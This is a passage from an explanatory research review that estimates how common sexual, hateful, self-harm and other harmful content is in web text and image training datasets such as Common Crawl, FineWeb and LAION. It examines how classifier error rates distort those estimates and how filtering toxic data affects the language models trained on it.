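| Self-inflicted harm | 1.4% | 0.9% | −0.6% |
| Ideological harm | 1.6% | 0.2% | −2.5% |
| Hate and violence | 2.2% | 0.2% | −3.4% |

### Why the correction fails

The algebra is correct, but the false-positive rates come from pages unlike most of those in a random crawl. A random crawl consists mostly of pages such as shops, recipes and company websites, which a language model is unlikely to mistake for hate speech. The test set contains many pages that touch on a harm without promoting it. For hate and violence, 59 of its pages are Topical, including the news reports on which TTP performs worst.

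TTP flagged 0.2% of random pages for hate and violence, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.2% of the harmless ones. Its false-positive rate on ordinary pages is therefore less than a tenth of its rate on the test set. If its recall is still 0.61 on ordinary pages, the true rate of toxic hate and violence is between zero and about 0.3%.

The 1.4% figure for sexual content has the same flaw, even though it looks reasonable. If TTP makes almost no such mistakes on ordinary pages, the true rate would be 2.2 ÷ 0.87, or about 2.5%. The data aren't enough to determine where the true rate falls between 1.4% and 2.5%.

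Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when harmful items are more common in the test set than in the data, as long as the classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate in both. The problem was therefore the choice of difficult non-toxic pages, rather than the addition of extra toxic ones. Another of Mendu and colleagues' tests shows how much the error rate can vary. On 1,680 sentences that OpenAI had collected for testing moderation tools, TTP had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.91, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless sentences.

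Borrowed error rates can also distort comparisons between datasets. The test pages all came from Common Crawl, but Mendu and colleagues also used TTP on C4 and FineWeb. Those datasets contain more news, so TTP probably makes more false positives there. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this problem in language models that grade exam answers. In one comparison of two models, using the same error rates for both produced a confident result that favoured the wrong model. In simulations with a poor grader, the correction could leave the comparison further from the truth than the raw scores did. The error grows as recall and the false-positive rate get closer together, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

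### What a rare category requires

For a rare category, the false-positive rate has to be far below the category's true rate. Otherwise false alarms outnumber the real cases, as they did in the earlier example with only 4 toxic pages in 1,000. Measuring such a low error rate takes a large random sample, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a thousand random harmless pages would produce only one false alarm on average.

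Researchers can save some of this work by reading a random sample of the pages that the classifier flagged. TTP flagged roughly 2,000 of a million Common Crawl pages for hate and violence. If experts read a random 300 of those, they could estimate TTP's precision on real data to within about six percentage points. Finding the pages TTP missed would still take a lot of work, because the experts would have to search the 998,000 or so that it did not flag.

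It may be better to estimate the rate directly from human labels, without a classifier. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with using the same number of labels to correct a classifier's count. When the classifier makes both kinds of error equally often, the corrected count is most likely to be more precise if about half of the items belong to the category, and it loses that advantage as the category becomes rare. Known CSAM is an exception to much of this, since software can match files against a database of previously identified images.

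### What a confidence interval covers

A large sample gives a narrow confidence interval. If a classifier flags 0.2% of a million pages, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.19% to 0.21%. This range reflects how much the flagged share would vary between samples of that size. The classifier would make the same kinds of mistakes on every sample, so the interval can't be used to judge how many of the flagged pages are hateful.

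Lee and colleagues simulated this with a grader that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true rates. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the two kinds of error canceled out. An interval that also allowed for uncertainty about the grader's error rates contained it about 95% of the time.

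Such an interval would be much wider for TTP. Even if the 491 test pages had been a random sample, four false positives among 450 pages would be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.4% to 2.4%. With an observed rate of 2.2%, this uncertainty alone means the true rate of toxic sexual content could be anywhere from zero to about 2.1%. Running TTP on more pages would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of pages people have labelled.

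## Which kinds of harmful text are most common in web datasets?

Sexual content is the most common kind of toxic text on the raw web, but other categories become more common than it after developers filter the pages. The main evidence comes from Mendu and colleagues, who used their GPT-4o prompt, TTP, to label 3 million English pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. TTP makes enough mistakes that a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two categories may not be real.

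| Harm | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Toxic, FineWeb | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 | Topical, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
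| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Any of the five | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual. The largest toxic category in C4 is illegal activities, at 0.7%, and in FineWeb it is self-inflicted harm, at 1.6%. Hate and violence is the smallest toxic category, or tied for smallest, in all three datasets. But it is the largest category in all three among Topical pages, which discuss harmful subjects without promoting them. FineWeb has about twelve pages that discuss hatred or violence for each one that promotes it. Common Crawl has more than four toxic sexual pages for each one that discusses sex neutrally.

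These categories are broad. Explicit pornography apparently makes up 78% of the toxic sexual pages TTP found in Common Crawl. (The paper's wording is "overall toxic content", but sexual pages of every kind are only 54% of that.) In C4 and FineWeb, 52% is milder sexual material, such as racy descriptions of people. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts account for 91% of the self-inflicted category across the datasets. In the illegal activities category, 47% of the content concerns smuggling and 33% hacking.

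The toxic figures for C4 add up to 2.4%, but the total is 2.1%, because a page can be toxic in more than one way. A page that sells drugs and glorifies overdosing, for example, counts under both illegal activities and self-inflicted harm but only once in the total. In FineWeb, the toxic figures add up to 0.4 points more than the 3.9% total, so roughly one toxic page in ten has a second toxic label. The Topical figures add up almost exactly to their totals, which is odd because a news report on a racist arson attack ought to count under both hate and crime, and the paper does not explain why.

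Even the small percentages amount to many pages. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports 24 billion English documents in a recent version of FineWeb. If the rates in the table hold for all of it, about 380 million pages fall under self-inflicted harm (1.6%) and about 72 million under hate and violence (0.3%). Many of these will be copies of the same page from different crawls.

### How filters change the ranking

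It may seem strange that self-inflicted harm is more common in FineWeb than in the raw crawl, 1.6% against 0.9%. No one added such pages. A category's share after filtering depends on how well its pages survive compared with all the others:

share after = share before × (fraction of the category kept ÷ fraction of all pages kept).

Suppose a raw crawl has 10,000 pages, and 90 of them (0.9%) promote self-harm. A quality filter removes 6,000 pages, including 26 of the 90. The other 64 make up 1.6% of the 4,000 pages left, so the share of self-harm pages has nearly doubled even though the filter removed more than a quarter of them.

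Quality filters mostly remove harmless clutter. Mendu and colleagues sorted pages by subject, using a program from *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), and found a higher proportion of shopping sites in Common Crawl than in the filtered datasets C4 and FineWeb, which had more news, health, law and "people and society". *Data, Data Everywhere* itself studied more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots and found the largest proportions of high-quality pages in science, health and law, while adult pages and online communities were mostly of low quality. A filter that favours well-written articles will therefore keep many pages about crime, illness and racism, which is why Topical pages make up 3.4% of Common Crawl but 10.6% of FineWeb. Such a filter probably also lets through more toxic pages that look like articles, such as a fluent guide to an extreme diet or a long essay on a conspiracy theory.

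Filters remove much of the pornography in web data because it does badly on quality and tends to sit on dedicated websites, which developers can block by address without reading a page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million banned domains, many of them adult sites, and a system that scores other addresses for suspicious words. FineWeb has a similar address filter, but there is no comparable list of websites about starving oneself. C4's list of "dirty" words mostly concerns sex. Toxic sexual content falls from 2.2% in Common Crawl to 0.9% in FineWeb and 0.5% in C4.

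Luccioni and Viviano had seen the same pattern in 2021, when they tested a popular quality filter on their sample of Common Crawl. The filter uses a language model trained on text such as Wikipedia and measures each page's "perplexity", or how badly the model predicts its words. They split the pages into three equal groups by perplexity. Three or more sexual terms appeared on 3.11% of the pages in the worst group but only 0.42% in the best. The DELIMIT classifier flagged hate speech on 5.66% of the pages in the worst group and 5.77% in the best. Perplexity doesn't identify hate speech because hateful text can be well written.

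Differences in how often pages survive filtering may not fully explain FineWeb's self-harm figure. In tests, roughly four in ten of the pages TTP flagged for self-inflicted harm were false positives, and FineWeb contains more health pages that it could misclassify. If the same proportion of its flags were wrong in FineWeb, the true figure would be about 0.9%, level with sexual content and illegal activities. The share in C4 also fell, to 0.4%, although C4's makers favoured well-formed prose too. C4 comes from a single month in 2019 and FineWeb from more than a decade of crawls, so some of the difference could come from the original pages rather than the filtering. The fall in sexual content is much better established, because it is large and TTP is most accurate on that category.

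### Why estimates of hate speech differ twentyfold

Using two classifiers, Luccioni and Viviano estimated in 2021 that 4 to 5% of Common Crawl pages contained hate speech. Mendu and colleagues later put the figure at 0.2%, even though their category also includes violence. The two studies' figures for sexual content were much closer. Luccioni and Viviano found at least one sexual term on 2.36% of pages, while Mendu and colleagues used TTP to label 2.2% as toxic for sexual content. Hate speech therefore appeared about twice as common as sexual content in the earlier study, but about a tenth as common in the later one.

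Some of the gap comes from how the studies define hate. Mendu and colleagues classify pages that only discuss hatred or violence as Topical, and these make up another 1.2% of Common Crawl. Some of the debates about racial supremacy that HateSonar flagged would probably belong in that category too. Including the Topical pages raises the 2025 figure to 1.4% and narrows the gap to three- or fourfold.

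Both classifiers were also trained on social media and forum posts, which are often one sentence long, so they detected individual hateful remarks rather than hateful pages. The examples that Luccioni and Viviano print are such remarks, including a passing insult about "stupid" Arabs. A single remark like this, far down a comment thread, may have been enough for a classifier to flag the page. TTP's instructions are to judge the page as a whole, and a thread about football with one racist comment doesn't systematically promote hatred.

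Pornography explains some of the rest, because DELIMIT often flagged adult sites that mentioned ethnic violence. TTP can label such a page toxic for both hate and sexual content, but its low total for hate suggests that it usually applies only the sexual label.

The remaining difference is probably due to false positives, which easily outnumber real cases when a category is rare. Counting the toxic pages that TTP misses would raise its estimate only from 0.2% to about 0.3%. The share of toxic pages may also have changed since the older study's late-2020 crawl, but a twentyfold change is unlikely.

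For pages that promote hatred, 0.2 to 0.3% is the better estimate. The 2021 figures are more useful as a rough upper limit on pages with any hateful language, which still matters because models are trained on the comments along with the article. People still quote the figures without that qualification. For example, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites the 2021 study for the claim that 2 to 6% of Common Crawl pages contain hate speech.

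### A larger count from 2026

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) scored about 500 million documents from Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents that scored 3 or more contained 5.5% of the tokens.

This 5.5% is not far from the 4.1% for Common Crawl, but it's weak support for that figure. The scores came from the classifier in *Safety Pretraining*. Its developers trained it on FineWeb pages that a small OpenAI model had scored, and they accepted false alarms in order to catch as much unsafe text as possible. False alarms mattered little to Minder and colleagues, because they were adding moral commentary to the flagged documents and to an equal amount of safe text. But false alarms can inflate an estimate of prevalence, so the 5.5% may well be too high. It also combines every kind of harm,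 so it doesn't show which kinds are most common.

### Other languages

No published count gives a breakdown like Mendu and colleagues' for a language other than English, but the closest is for Portuguese. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) used GPT-4o to score about 200,000 random Common Crawl pages for offensive content, from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave 94% of the pages a 0 and about 3% a score of 3 or more. A score of 3 meant crude stereotypes or tasteless jokes. About 1% of pages scored 5, which meant explicit pornography, hate speech or extremism. The overall level is similar to English, but the scale gives pornography and hate speech the same score and leaves out self-harm and crime unless a page is also offensive.

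For most other languages, the only figures are for pornography, which people can count by reading a small sample. In *HPLT 3.0*, a collection of filtered web text in almost 200 languages, native or fluent speakers read 50 to 1,000 random documents in each of 23 languages. Pornography made up less than 2% of documents in most of them. The 95% confidence intervals were 0 to 2% for English, 2 to 4% for Finnish and 2 to 7% for Norwegian Bokmål. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes the previous version, reports 0 to 2% for most languages and a maximum of 6%, for Turkish. These samples are too small to show whether Norwegian has more pornography than Turkish, or whether either figure is mostly chance.

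The highest shares of harmful text come from datasets meant for training translation programs. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an audit by Caswell and others, 51 volunteers read about 100 sentences per language from five web-crawled datasets. One of these, CCAligned, pairs sentences with supposed translations. Across 65 languages, an average of 5.3% of its pairs were pornographic, and in 11 languages the share was above 10%. It reached 24% for Oromo, spoken in Ethiopia and Kenya, and 18% for Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal.

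Very little of the text labelled Oromo or Wolof was in those languages. Only 2% of the Oromo pairs were correct translations, and 95% of the Wolof pairs contained non-language content, such as codes or fragments. When the software that builds these datasets can't find text in languages with few web pages, it seems to collect junk, which on the web is often pornographic. That can't be the whole explanation, because 59% of the Latvian pairs were correct and 14% were pornographic. With samples of 100 pairs, the pornographic share for Oromo could be from about 17% to 33%.

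A developer who trains on all of CCAligned would meet less pornography than these averages suggest, because the worst languages are among the smallest. Oromo had about 22,000 pairs and Spanish 98 million. Weighting each language by its size lowers the average from 5.3% to 2.9%. The other datasets in the audit had less:

| Dataset | Type | Pornographic, weighted by size | Otherwise offensive, weighted by size |
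|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Translation pairs | 2.86% | 0.00% |
| ParaCrawl | Translation pairs | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| WikiMatrix | Translation pairs from Wikipedia | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OSCAR | Single-language text | 1.63% | 0.18% |
| mC4 | Single-language text | 0.08% | 0.03% |

The last column is some of the best evidence that pornography is more common than hate speech, because people read and labelled the sentences. In OSCAR, they marked about nine sentences as pornographic for every one they marked as offensive in some other way. The ratio is rough because the weighted figures depend heavily on a few hundred sentences from the largest languages. A volunteer judging one sentence at a time may also miss hate speech that is obvious from the rest of the page.

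Two other multilingual projects each report a figure that doesn't measure the prevalence of harmful text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open language model, describes removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. That percentage is fixed, so it would be the same however toxic the documents were. *The German Commons* (2025), which presents a dataset of openly licensed German text, reports that no paragraph scored above 3 in any category of Celadon, the classifier for historical texts. The paper describes the scale as running from 0 to 7, but Celadon's developers describe one that stops at 3, in which case no paragraph could have scored higher. An average of 95% of paragraphs scored 0, so this text probably contains less bias and violence than an ordinary crawl.

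### Searching a whole dataset

These studies all rely on samples or classifier scores. Altemir Marinas and colleagues instead made the data searchable. They argue that samples can miss rare clusters of harmful pages, and a simple calculation supports this. If a forum has 1,000 pages in a dataset of 24 billion, a random sample of a million pages has about a 4% chance of including any of them.

They used Elasticsearch, a standard search engine, to index the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, after a Swiss AI project had filtered them. The filtered text came to about 1.5 terabytes. They also indexed the 95 crawls in a version of FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, but had not yet merged them and searched only three. The index supports searches for exact phrases, approximate spellings or combinations of words. It returns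 matching passages with their web addresses, usually in under a fifth of a second, though approximate searches of the German text took about 3.5 seconds on average.

The index is good at finding known text. In searches for random passages of 10 to 300 words from the Swiss German data, it found at least 99.5% of them. Someone who suspects that a model is reciting an extremist pamphlet could use such an index to check whether the pamphlet was in the training data and which site it came from.

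It's much less useful for measuring how much harmful text there is. The team searched for terms from a dictionary of slurs and insults, including "halt die Fresse", a rude German phrase for "shut up". The top results included a translation site, a parody encyclopedia and a mug sold by a rock band. A search of the educational data for "vaccines cause autism" returned anti-vaccine pages, but the best match was a parenting site explaining that vaccines don't cause autism. Altemir Marinas and colleagues report how many hits each kind of search produced, but they don't estimate how many were harmful or give a share for any category. The hit counts may also be incomplete. Elasticsearch normally stops counting at 10,000, and the averages for the three large languages are mostly between 4,000 and 9,500, so the most common terms could have reached that limit.

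Searching also requires knowing what to look for. A pro-anorexia forum whose members have invented their own vocabulary won't turn up in a search for the usual terms. An index could still make sampling more useful. If a classifier finds one such forum in a random sample of a million pages, a search for its web address or slang could show how much more of it is in the dataset.

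## Which kinds of harmful content are most common in image datasets?

Sexual images are the most common harmful images that researchers have counted in LAION's datasets, at about 2 to 3% of all images in them. Violent images may be common too, but few audits have counted them separately.

### What harmless searches returned

One early audit used keyword searches, which have much the same drawbacks for images as for text. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed everyday words into LAION-400M's public search page in September 2021, the month the dataset came out. Words with even a slight connection to women, such as "aunty", "mummy" and the Spanish "abuela" (grandmother), returned pictures that clearly came from pornographic sites. So did "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "big" and "small". Some of the pictures showed rape, and others were doctored photographs of female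 celebrities.

These results prove that the dataset contained such images, but they don't show how many. The search page used CLIP to find the images that best matched the query. If CLIP associates "aunty" with pornography, a few dozen pornographic images among 414 million could fill the first page of results. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that the search tool might have caused the pattern, so they also counted captions.

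"Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes" (2021) examined every image in LAION-400M whose caption contained "Desi" (a term for South Asian people), "Nun" or "Latina", and checked the caption and web address for seven words, including "porn", "rape", "adult" and "hot". At least one of these words appeared for 34% of the "Desi" images, 28% of the "Latina" images and 16% of the "Nun" images. LAION had announced that less than 1% of the whole dataset was NSFW (not safe for work). Its own tags rated 79% of the "Desi" images with at least one of the seven words as unlikely to be NSFW.

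LAION's tags probably missed a lot of pornography, but the word check was also crude. "Hot" and "adult" have innocent uses, and "hot" is part of "photo", so a check that matched parts of words would have flagged ordinary photographs. The three groups also made up only about 0.02% of the dataset, and the team chose them because searches for those words kept returning pornography. The counts therefore can't confirm or refute LAION's figure for the whole dataset.

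*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) searched LAION-2B-en for each country's name followed by "body" and examined the 100 closest images. On average, 22% showed nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 90%. This is good evidence of a stereotype in the data or in the search tool, but the top 100 results per country can't show how common nudity is among the dataset's two billion images.

### How many captions are hateful

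Two years later, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared estimates of how common hateful captions were in LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B-en. The team took 100,000 random captions from each of LAION-400M's 32 files and each of LAION-2B-en's 128 files, which gave 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions respectively.

They scored the captions with pysentimiento, a free language toolkit whose hate speech model looks for racism and misogyny. It gives each caption three scores between 0 and 1: one for hateful language, one for whether the hate targets a specific group, and one for aggression. From these they calculated what they called the Hate Content Rate:

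Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions that score above the threshold ÷ captions sampled).

The main version of the measure counts a caption if any of its three scores is above 0.5. By that measure, the rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. That is about five more captions in every 10,000, a relative increase of about 15%.

The paper's own headline figure is "nearly 12%", because the team made a deliberately cautious comparison. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the audit, gives the formula. It compares the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the larger dataset with the top of the interval for the smaller one:

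(0.341 − 0.304) ÷ 0.304 ≈ 12%.

Hateful language was the most common of the three in both datasets, followed by targeted hate and then aggression. At the loosest thresholds, the rates in LAION-2B-en were 0.7% for hateful captions, 0.25% for targeted and 0.04% for aggressive ones, compared with 0.6%, 0.2% and 0.03% in LAION-400M.

The difference between the datasets is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate of hateful captions was between 0.26% and 0.33% in every file of LAION-400M, and between 0.297% and 0.382% in every file of LAION-2B-en. The overall level is less certain because it depends on how accurately pysentimiento classifies captions, and the audit doesn't give its error rate on them. One printed example, a joke asking anyone who knows a certain man to tell him to burn his pants, scored 0.517 for aggression, which was high enough to be counted. Another, a headline complaining that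 Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, scored 0.902 for hate, though readers could reasonably disagree about whether it is hateful.

### Why the larger dataset had a higher rate

Birhane and colleagues' rates imply about 1.2 million hateful captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en, mostly because the second dataset is more than five times larger. The rate was also higher in the second dataset, which they present as evidence that hateful content increases with scale. But if LAION had collected more pairs in exactly the same way from the same kinds of pages, the rate should have stayed about the same, so the two collections must have differed in some way other than size.

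The team suggests two possible differences between the datasets. LAION may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl as it tried to reach billions of images. It also lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.3 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, which let in captions that describe their images less accurately and might include more spam and abuse.

The audit tested neither explanation, although the second would be easy to check. LAION publishes the CLIP score of every pair, so researchers could calculate the Hate Content Rate for pairs scoring between 0.28 and 0.3 and compare it with the rate for the rest. If the two rates were about the same, the looser cutoff would not explain the rise.

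### Hateful captions on harmless images

In the 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues also tested whether hateful captions tend to accompany sexual images. They split their LAION-2B-en sample at LAION's recommended threshold, which treats an image as NSFW if its score is at least 0.5, and compared the captions of the two groups.

| Captions scoring above 0.5 | On images marked NSFW | On all other images |
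|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6.25% | 0.24% |
| Targeted | 2.71% | 0.03% |
| Aggressive | 0.22% | 0.00% |

A caption on an NSFW image was about 26 times as likely to be scored hateful. This is probably partly because the hate model flags misogyny, and some pornographic captions describe violence against women. Even so, NSFW and hate scores were weakly correlated across all captions, at 0.23, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

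Most hateful captions are in fact attached to images that the filter would keep, because there are so many more of those images. The audit doesn't give the share of its sample that was NSFW, but its other figures imply one. If that share is x, then

6.25x + 0.24(1 − x) = 0.344,

which makes x about 1.7%. In a million pairs, there would be about 17,000 NSFW images, with roughly 1,060 hateful captions among them. The other 983,000 images would have about 2,360. Removing every NSFW image would therefore remove only about three in ten of the hateful captions.

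Birhane and colleagues read captions on both sides of the cutoff and found that some about sexual violence against women were paired with inoffensive pictures. The 2021 audit had found the same mismatch. Website owners sometimes fill alt-text with keywords to attract search engines, which may explain part of it. An image classifier can't detect these captions because it analyzes only the image. The team recommends filtering the text and images together.

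### How common sexual images are

Schuhmann and colleagues report that LAION's classifier marked 3% of the images in LAION-5B as NSFW, which would be about 175 million images. This share is close to the 2.2% of Common Crawl pages that Mendu and colleagues labelled as toxic sexual content using a prompt, though the two definitions differ. It is higher than the 1.7% implied by the caption audit, possibly because that audit covered only English captions.

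To train the classifier, LAION collected about 682,000 images, mostly by searching LAION-400M for keywords. It sorted them into five classes: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai (pornographic anime) and "sexy". The last three count as NSFW, so the 3% includes pictures that are suggestive but not explicit. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) notes that the dataset also contained links to suspected CSAM, which LAION removed in a later version.

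False positives could account for much of the 3%. An early version of the classifier caught 96% of the NSFW images in a test but also flagged 8% of the safe ones. It must wrongly flag a much smaller share of ordinary web images, since it flagged only 3% of the dataset. LAION later switched to a CLIP-based version, which labelled 96.1% of 3,000 test images correctly. But if that version wrongly flags even 1% of safe web images, about a third of the images it marked NSFW are false positives.

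### Why there are fewer counts of violence

Neither LAION's paper nor the audits by Birhane and colleagues give a share for violent images. LAION also ran a second classifier, Q16, to detect a wider range of inappropriate images. It is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether any of the material might offend or distress viewers.

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) describes Q16, a classifier its developers made by adapting CLIP with a collection of photographs that people had rated on moral grounds. According to Helff and colleagues, most photographs in that collection show violence or hate and almost none are sexual, so Q16 had many violent examples to learn from. But it only sorts images into appropriate and inappropriate, and does not identify which harm they show.

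Q16's developers used another model to write ten captions for each image Q16 had flagged in two earlier datasets, then displayed the most frequent words as a word cloud. Schuhmann and colleagues made a similar word cloud for the flagged images in LAION, using their existing alt-text. It includes pornographic terms as well as "weapons", "murder", "terror" and "racism". It also includes "zombie" and "Halloween", since Q16 can flag costumes, films and games. The word cloud shows roughly which subjects come up most often, but not what percentage of LAION's images are violent.

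Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard, an image classifier that sorts images into nine harm categories, on ImageNet, an older collection of 1.3 million photographs sorted by subject. It placed about 105,000 of them in a harm category and judged 20,000, or 1.5% of the dataset, unsafe. One of the unsafe images was labeled "bath tub" but mainly showed explicit nudity.

Weapons and substance abuse was the largest category of unsafe images in ImageNet, with 11,000 of the 20,000. This reflects ImageNet's design, which includes whole classes for rifles, assault rifles and tanks. The category was also prominent in a newer collection of AI-generated pictures. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) report in *No Safe Dose* that LlavaGuard classified 1.2% of the images in that collection as unsafe, and 37.5% of those were in this category.

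LlavaGuard has a separate category for violence, so neither figure counts it. Under its rules, a photograph of a soldier holding a rifle at a checkpoint can be safe, while one of somebody drinking from a bottle of alcohol can be unsafe. Neither collection is a random sample of the web, so we can't tell from these shares how common weapons are in LAION.

| Dataset | Classifier | Images flagged | Separate result for violence? |
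|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | LAION's first NSFW tags | Under 1% | No |
| LAION-5B | LAION's NSFW classifier | 3% | No |
| LAION-5B, English part | Q16 | Shown as a word cloud | No |
| ImageNet | Q16 | About 3% | No |
| ImageNet | LlavaGuard | 1.5% | Yes |

The last two rows show how much a count depends on the classifier. Q16 flagged more than 40,000 ImageNet photographs, twice as many as LlavaGuard. Helff and colleagues looked through them and found that Q16 had failed to separate harmless pictures of weapons from dangerous ones. Classifiers with similar totals can also flag mostly different images. The general-purpose model that they built LlavaGuard from flagged 23,000 images, close to LlavaGuard's 20,000, but these included only 22% of the images that LlavaGuard rated unsafe.

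### Tools or priorities

Some of the gap between counts of nudity and counts of violence exists because the tools are worse at detecting violence. LAION's NSFW score doesn't measure violence, and neither do other filters of its kind. Helff and colleagues tested two of these filters on all nine of their content categories, and both scored about 50%, no better than guessing, because they passed nearly everything except nudity and pornography. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a study of AI-generated images, classifiers caught almost every sexual image but missed about four in ten violent ones. Violence is also harder to judge from a single picture, since a wounded man could be a crime victim or an actor in a film.

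Developers' priorities influenced which tools existed. LAION collected 682,000 images to train a classifier of sexual content, and it could have searched for pictures of fights or injuries in the same way. It then published an NSFW score for every image but no equivalent score for violence. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, describes one with separate outputs for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Researchers had used this classifier to estimate the overall share of unsafe images in LAION-400M and LAION-2B, but its developers had trained it on only 800 images.

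LAION clearly put more effort into measuring sexual content than violence, but it doesn't explain why. It could have made a rough count of violent images without a better classifier by having a few people look through a random thousand of the images Q16 had already flagged and record how many were violent. That would have missed any violence Q16 overlooked, but it would have given a minimum figure.

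## How does harmful text in training data affect language models?

Harmful text in training data can make a language model more likely to write similar text, better at recognising it, and more able to explain how to do harm. A model trained on the forum thread about starvation, for example, might learn to encourage users to skip meals, to recognise when a user's message resembles posts on that forum, and to describe ways of hiding weight loss. A developer would want the model to recognise such messages without learning the other two behaviours, but removing the thread affects all three.

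Researchers measure these effects by training several models that differ only in their data. This is expensive, so the models are small. Those in the main experiments have between 1 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns.

### Less toxic output, poorer recognition

For years, developers chose their filters mostly by intuition. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each to test the effects of those choices in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). In one set of experiments, they scored C4 documents for toxicity with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. They used a version of C4 without its "dirty word" filter, which left plenty of toxic text to remove.

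They then gave each model the beginnings of texts, including some about gender, race and religion, and used Perspective to score what it wrote next. To test how well each model recognised offensive or hateful text, they tuned it on labelled examples and had it classify new ones. They also tested it on questions from about 30 collections. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on the full dataset.

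| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (scores below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

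Longpre and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, though the gain was much larger than the loss. At a filter threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and recognition of toxic text by less than 2%. That small loss is probably real, because recognition got steadily worse as the filter got stricter, both in C4 and in the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, code and papers. It is still uncertain, because they give two sets of scores for training on all of C4, and these differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test.

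Recognition of abuse dropped sharply only at the strictest threshold, and mostly on hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest of those tests, but only from 91.2 to 89.4 on a more ordinary test of offensive language. A model that has seen little abuse can apparently still learn to spot the obvious kind from a few thousand labelled examples.

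The experiment used Perspective both to select documents for removal and to score the models' output, so the fall in toxic output shows that models write less of whatever the filter removes. It can't show what happens to harms that Perspective misses, such as polite encouragement to starve. Longpre and colleagues point out that the models may have answered questions less well because they had less training data. But a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 slightly improved the answers, so it matters which documents are removed.

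That quality filter, which kept text resembling Wikipedia and books, increased toxic output at every threshold, by 7 to 11%. Books may be part of the reason, since those in the Pile contained more profanity and sexual content than its other sources. But removing the highest-quality documents from C4 also increased toxic output, by about 10%, which is hard to explain.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should generally use pretraining to help models recognise toxicity, and wait until a later stage to control what the models write.

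### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took that idea further by asking whether toxic training data makes a model's toxicity easier to remove later. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

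The theory behind the experiment concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>| over all other concepts *j*,

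where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares one completely. If toxicity is entangled with, say, informal speech, then suppressing one will damage the other.

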